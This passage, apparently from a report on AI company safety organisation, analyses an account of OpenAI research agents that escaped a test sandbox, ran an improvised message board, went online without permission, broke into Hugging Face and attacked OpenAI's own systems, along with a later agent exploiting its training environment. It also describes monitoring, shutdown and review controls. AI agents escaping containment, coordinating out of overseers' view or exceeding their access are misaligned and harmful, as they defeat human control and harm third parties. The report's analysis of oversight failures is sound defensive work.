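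Large developers separate recommending safeguards from deciding on them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

A company also has to decide what counts as a launch. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that its processes for assessing the gravest risks under new laws applied to models it had deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases. Yet employees can give a model more access than customers would. In July, OpenAI said it had paused staff use of a new model that worked on long tasks, after incidents its earlier tests had not predicted. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. The shop company should therefore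 require a review before its own support staff try the refund assistant, though a lighter one than for a customer launch.

### Monitoring and incident response

Each group knows different things about what is normal and what is suspicious. Product staff know that refunds rise sharply after Christmas, researchers can tell a harmless oddity in the model's behaviour from a worrying one, and security staff know what an intruder's first steps look like. Whoever is on call at night has only one of these kinds of knowledge, so the instructions for each alert have to include the rest, or at least the telephone number of someone who has it.

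When on-call staff trace strange network traffic to a test, they still need to ask a researcher whether the test was supposed to produce it. Otherwise, they may close the alert because they know where the traffic came from, without knowing whether it is safe. The person on call should be able to stop the test without anybody's permission while waiting for the answer, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few hours of computing.

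When an alert becomes an incident, one person leads the response. Security engineers preserve evidence and cut off the intruder's access. Product engineers work out which customers are affected, and researchers examine why the model behaved as it did. The leader should also ask whether anyone has seen something similar before, messaging the whole company if necessary.

Teams should decide separately whether to restart work that was paused during an incident. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed each paused research job to determine whether it could safely resume. For every job, somebody should write down what has changed since it was stopped and which questions remain open. If the main open question is why the model acted as it did, repairing the software may not be enough.

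### The Hugging Face incident

Before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people at the company had seen signs of trouble on at least three occasions:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting online without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
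| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and the message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of a shared software store | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | The company learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | It wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
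| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity linked to the software store | Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The alert that led to the discovery came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, which had no part in the events at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to find out.

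The late-May sighting looks like a failure between teams: one group saw the problem, but the group that could act on it never heard about it. The June alert is harder to explain this way, because on-call staff already knew about the message board eight days before the July response began, yet the leaders of that response were unaware of it. OpenAI does not say which department these staff belonged to, but their job was to respond to alerts. So at least some of the information was probably lost within the response organisation, either between shifts or between the staff and their managers.

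In July the responders did what a good security team does after a break-in, including reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Their repairs would have stopped many human intruders for a while. But these intruders were models that OpenAI was about to start running again. Some of the models had been in training while the message board existed, and their agents soon built a new board.

OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products. The versions customers use have standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests, and a second model that can check risky actions before they happen. Before the incident, OpenAI's automatic monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning and actions, covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests.

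According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. In another OpenAI experiment after the incident, the standard ChatGPT setup made the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Both results support extending product safeguards to research. They also make the safeguards look somewhat too effective, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the incident to recognise this behaviour, and a monitor designed in June might have missed more.

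Almost everything known about the handovers comes from OpenAI alone, including the late-May sighting, the advice on 27 June, what the leaders did not know and the decision to resume. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI disclosed its connection, so OpenAI is not the only source for the attack itself. CrowdStrike, a security firm that advised OpenAI, helped validate key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report, but OpenAI describes their subject as the models' behaviour, not how its staff passed on warnings.

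Fortune (2026) reported in July that executives at other AI companies wanted more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report from a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August report is detailed on technical matters, but it does not name the team that saw the first signs or say whom that team told. OpenAI's judgement of the lapse also varies. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

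### What joining the teams would have changed

Closer work between research and security would have been most likely to help between late May and 7 July. If the team that saw an agent online without permission had included a security engineer, she would probably have reported it as a sandbox breach. On 5 July, a researcher who knew the models could have told the responders that a rebuilt software store would face the same agents again, and asked what those agents had learned. OpenAI could have made either change with just a shared task or a shared team, and both without altering anyone's reporting line.

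Someone who worked with both product and research might also have noticed the difference in safeguards. The company could have used its existing monitor on these tests, but it would have had to pay for the extra computing. An executive in charge of both departments could have refused that expense as easily as two separate executives could.

The first escape is weak evidence for joining the teams, because the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and no reorganisation would have told its engineers about a weakness that the software's own maker had not found. The weeks that followed are much stronger evidence. By late May staff had seen agents online without permission, and they could have stopped the runs without understanding the flaw. Stopping attackers early matters more than knowing each weakness in advance when they can keep discovering new ones,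 as the agents did soon after the July repair.

Joining the teams might even have made the June mistake more likely. The on-call staff traced the activity to a legitimate test and let it continue. Security engineers who worked beside the researchers would have understood the test better, but also been more used to strange behaviour in tests and more reluctant to ruin a colleague's run. A rule that any unapproved internet access stops the run would have helped whether or not the teams were joined.

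Better handovers also can't help when executives receive a warning and go ahead anyway, as The New York Times reported of OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests. These companies divide their teams differently, which suggests that team structure was at most part of the cause of these incidents.

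### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI said it would centralise its incident response. It now accepts that agents' behaviour does not always fit either of its two incident plans. It is adding to its safety plan a procedure for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and how urgently, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

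Those are the right gaps to close, because each matches a failure between May and July. With clear escalation rules, the late-May team would have had somewhere to send its report, and a named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. But OpenAI said much of the procedure was still to be done. It has not published the finished rules, so outsiders can't check whether they name a person for each decision or only list departments.

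Responders also needed a reliable way to stop a model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the suspect family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Responders can use it without having to find the researcher who started the job.

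OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a job starts only when somebody decides to stop it. On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent exploited a fault in its training environment to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the times from OpenAI's account. The monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to the most serious alerts, and it is unclear whether this was one. Either way, the delay was in human judgement, which a faster shutdown mechanism does not improve. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

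The largest organisational change is a set of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages:

| Stage | What changes | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test the model in isolation | Sandboxes and monitoring |
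| Staff use | The model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Many more people use it, and some intend harm | Training, filters and later investigation of suspicious accounts |

OpenAI considers the risk to change greatly when its staff start using a model. Before that, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI says it may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short.

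These reviews alone would not have caught the July incident, because the main model never left the research stage and OpenAI had no plan to release it. The September proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would have come closer. It would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for good results, so researchers and security staff would have to agree during training that the sandbox is adequate. OpenAI describes full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation, as an aspiration for now.

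OpenAI also now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. An employee who felt that nobody had listened in May could have used this process. But it leads to publication, and an employee with an urgent warning also needs a way to reach someone who can stop the run.

### Measures a manager can track

A manager who changes any of these steps will want to know whether the change has worked. Counting break-ins is of little use, since most companies have too few of them to show a trend and may not notice all of them. The following measures respond faster, but staff can improve every one of them without improving security:

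| Measure | How people can game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launches reviewed before the design is fixed | Hold a ten-minute meeting, or call the design "open" until the review has happened | Count the reviews that changed something |
| Time from finding to fix | Record the finding late, close it with a weak repair, or fix only the easy ones | Report the age of open findings and repeat the attacks |
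| Repeat findings | Describe an old weakness as a new one, or stop testing for it | Let someone outside both teams group findings by cause, and publish the number of tests |
| Overruled objections | Discourage people from objecting, or persuade them to withdraw | Ask reviewers privately what they decided not to raise |

The first measure needs an exact definition of "fixed". The day an engineer adds the first working code for a feature is a reasonable choice, because the company's systems record it. The target should be below 100%, since reviewing a change of wording that early would waste the specialists' time. A company can instead aim to review every launch that gives a model new functions, data or permissions.

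Time to fix is the easiest figure to misread. If a team closes nine findings in two days each and leaves a tenth, the most dangerous, open for three months, the average for closed findings is still two days. Reporting the age of the oldest open finding as well makes the delay visible. The starting date matters just as much. OpenAI began to stop the tests almost at once after the alert on 19 July, but that was nearly eight weeks after a team first saw an agent online without permission. After each incident, somebody should search old messages and closed alerts for the earliest sign and count from that date.

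Repeat findings show whether the company fixes causes or only individual examples. If the refund assistant obeys instructions in a photo in March and in a scanned receipt in June, both findings have the same cause, and the March fix was too narrow. The number of repeat findings will probably rise as the red team improves, so a manager who punishes the rise will make the team less curious. A better measure compares the number of repeats with the number of old attacks the team retried.

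Overruled objections are harder to interpret because neither a high nor a low number is clearly good. A product manager who overrules ten objections in a quarter may be reckless, or may be working with a security engineer who objects to everything. Whoever reviews the count has to read some of the objections and later compare them with what went wrong. A quarter with no overruled objections also deserves a close look, because the product team may have accepted every point, or the reviewers may have stopped raising objections they expected to be overruled.
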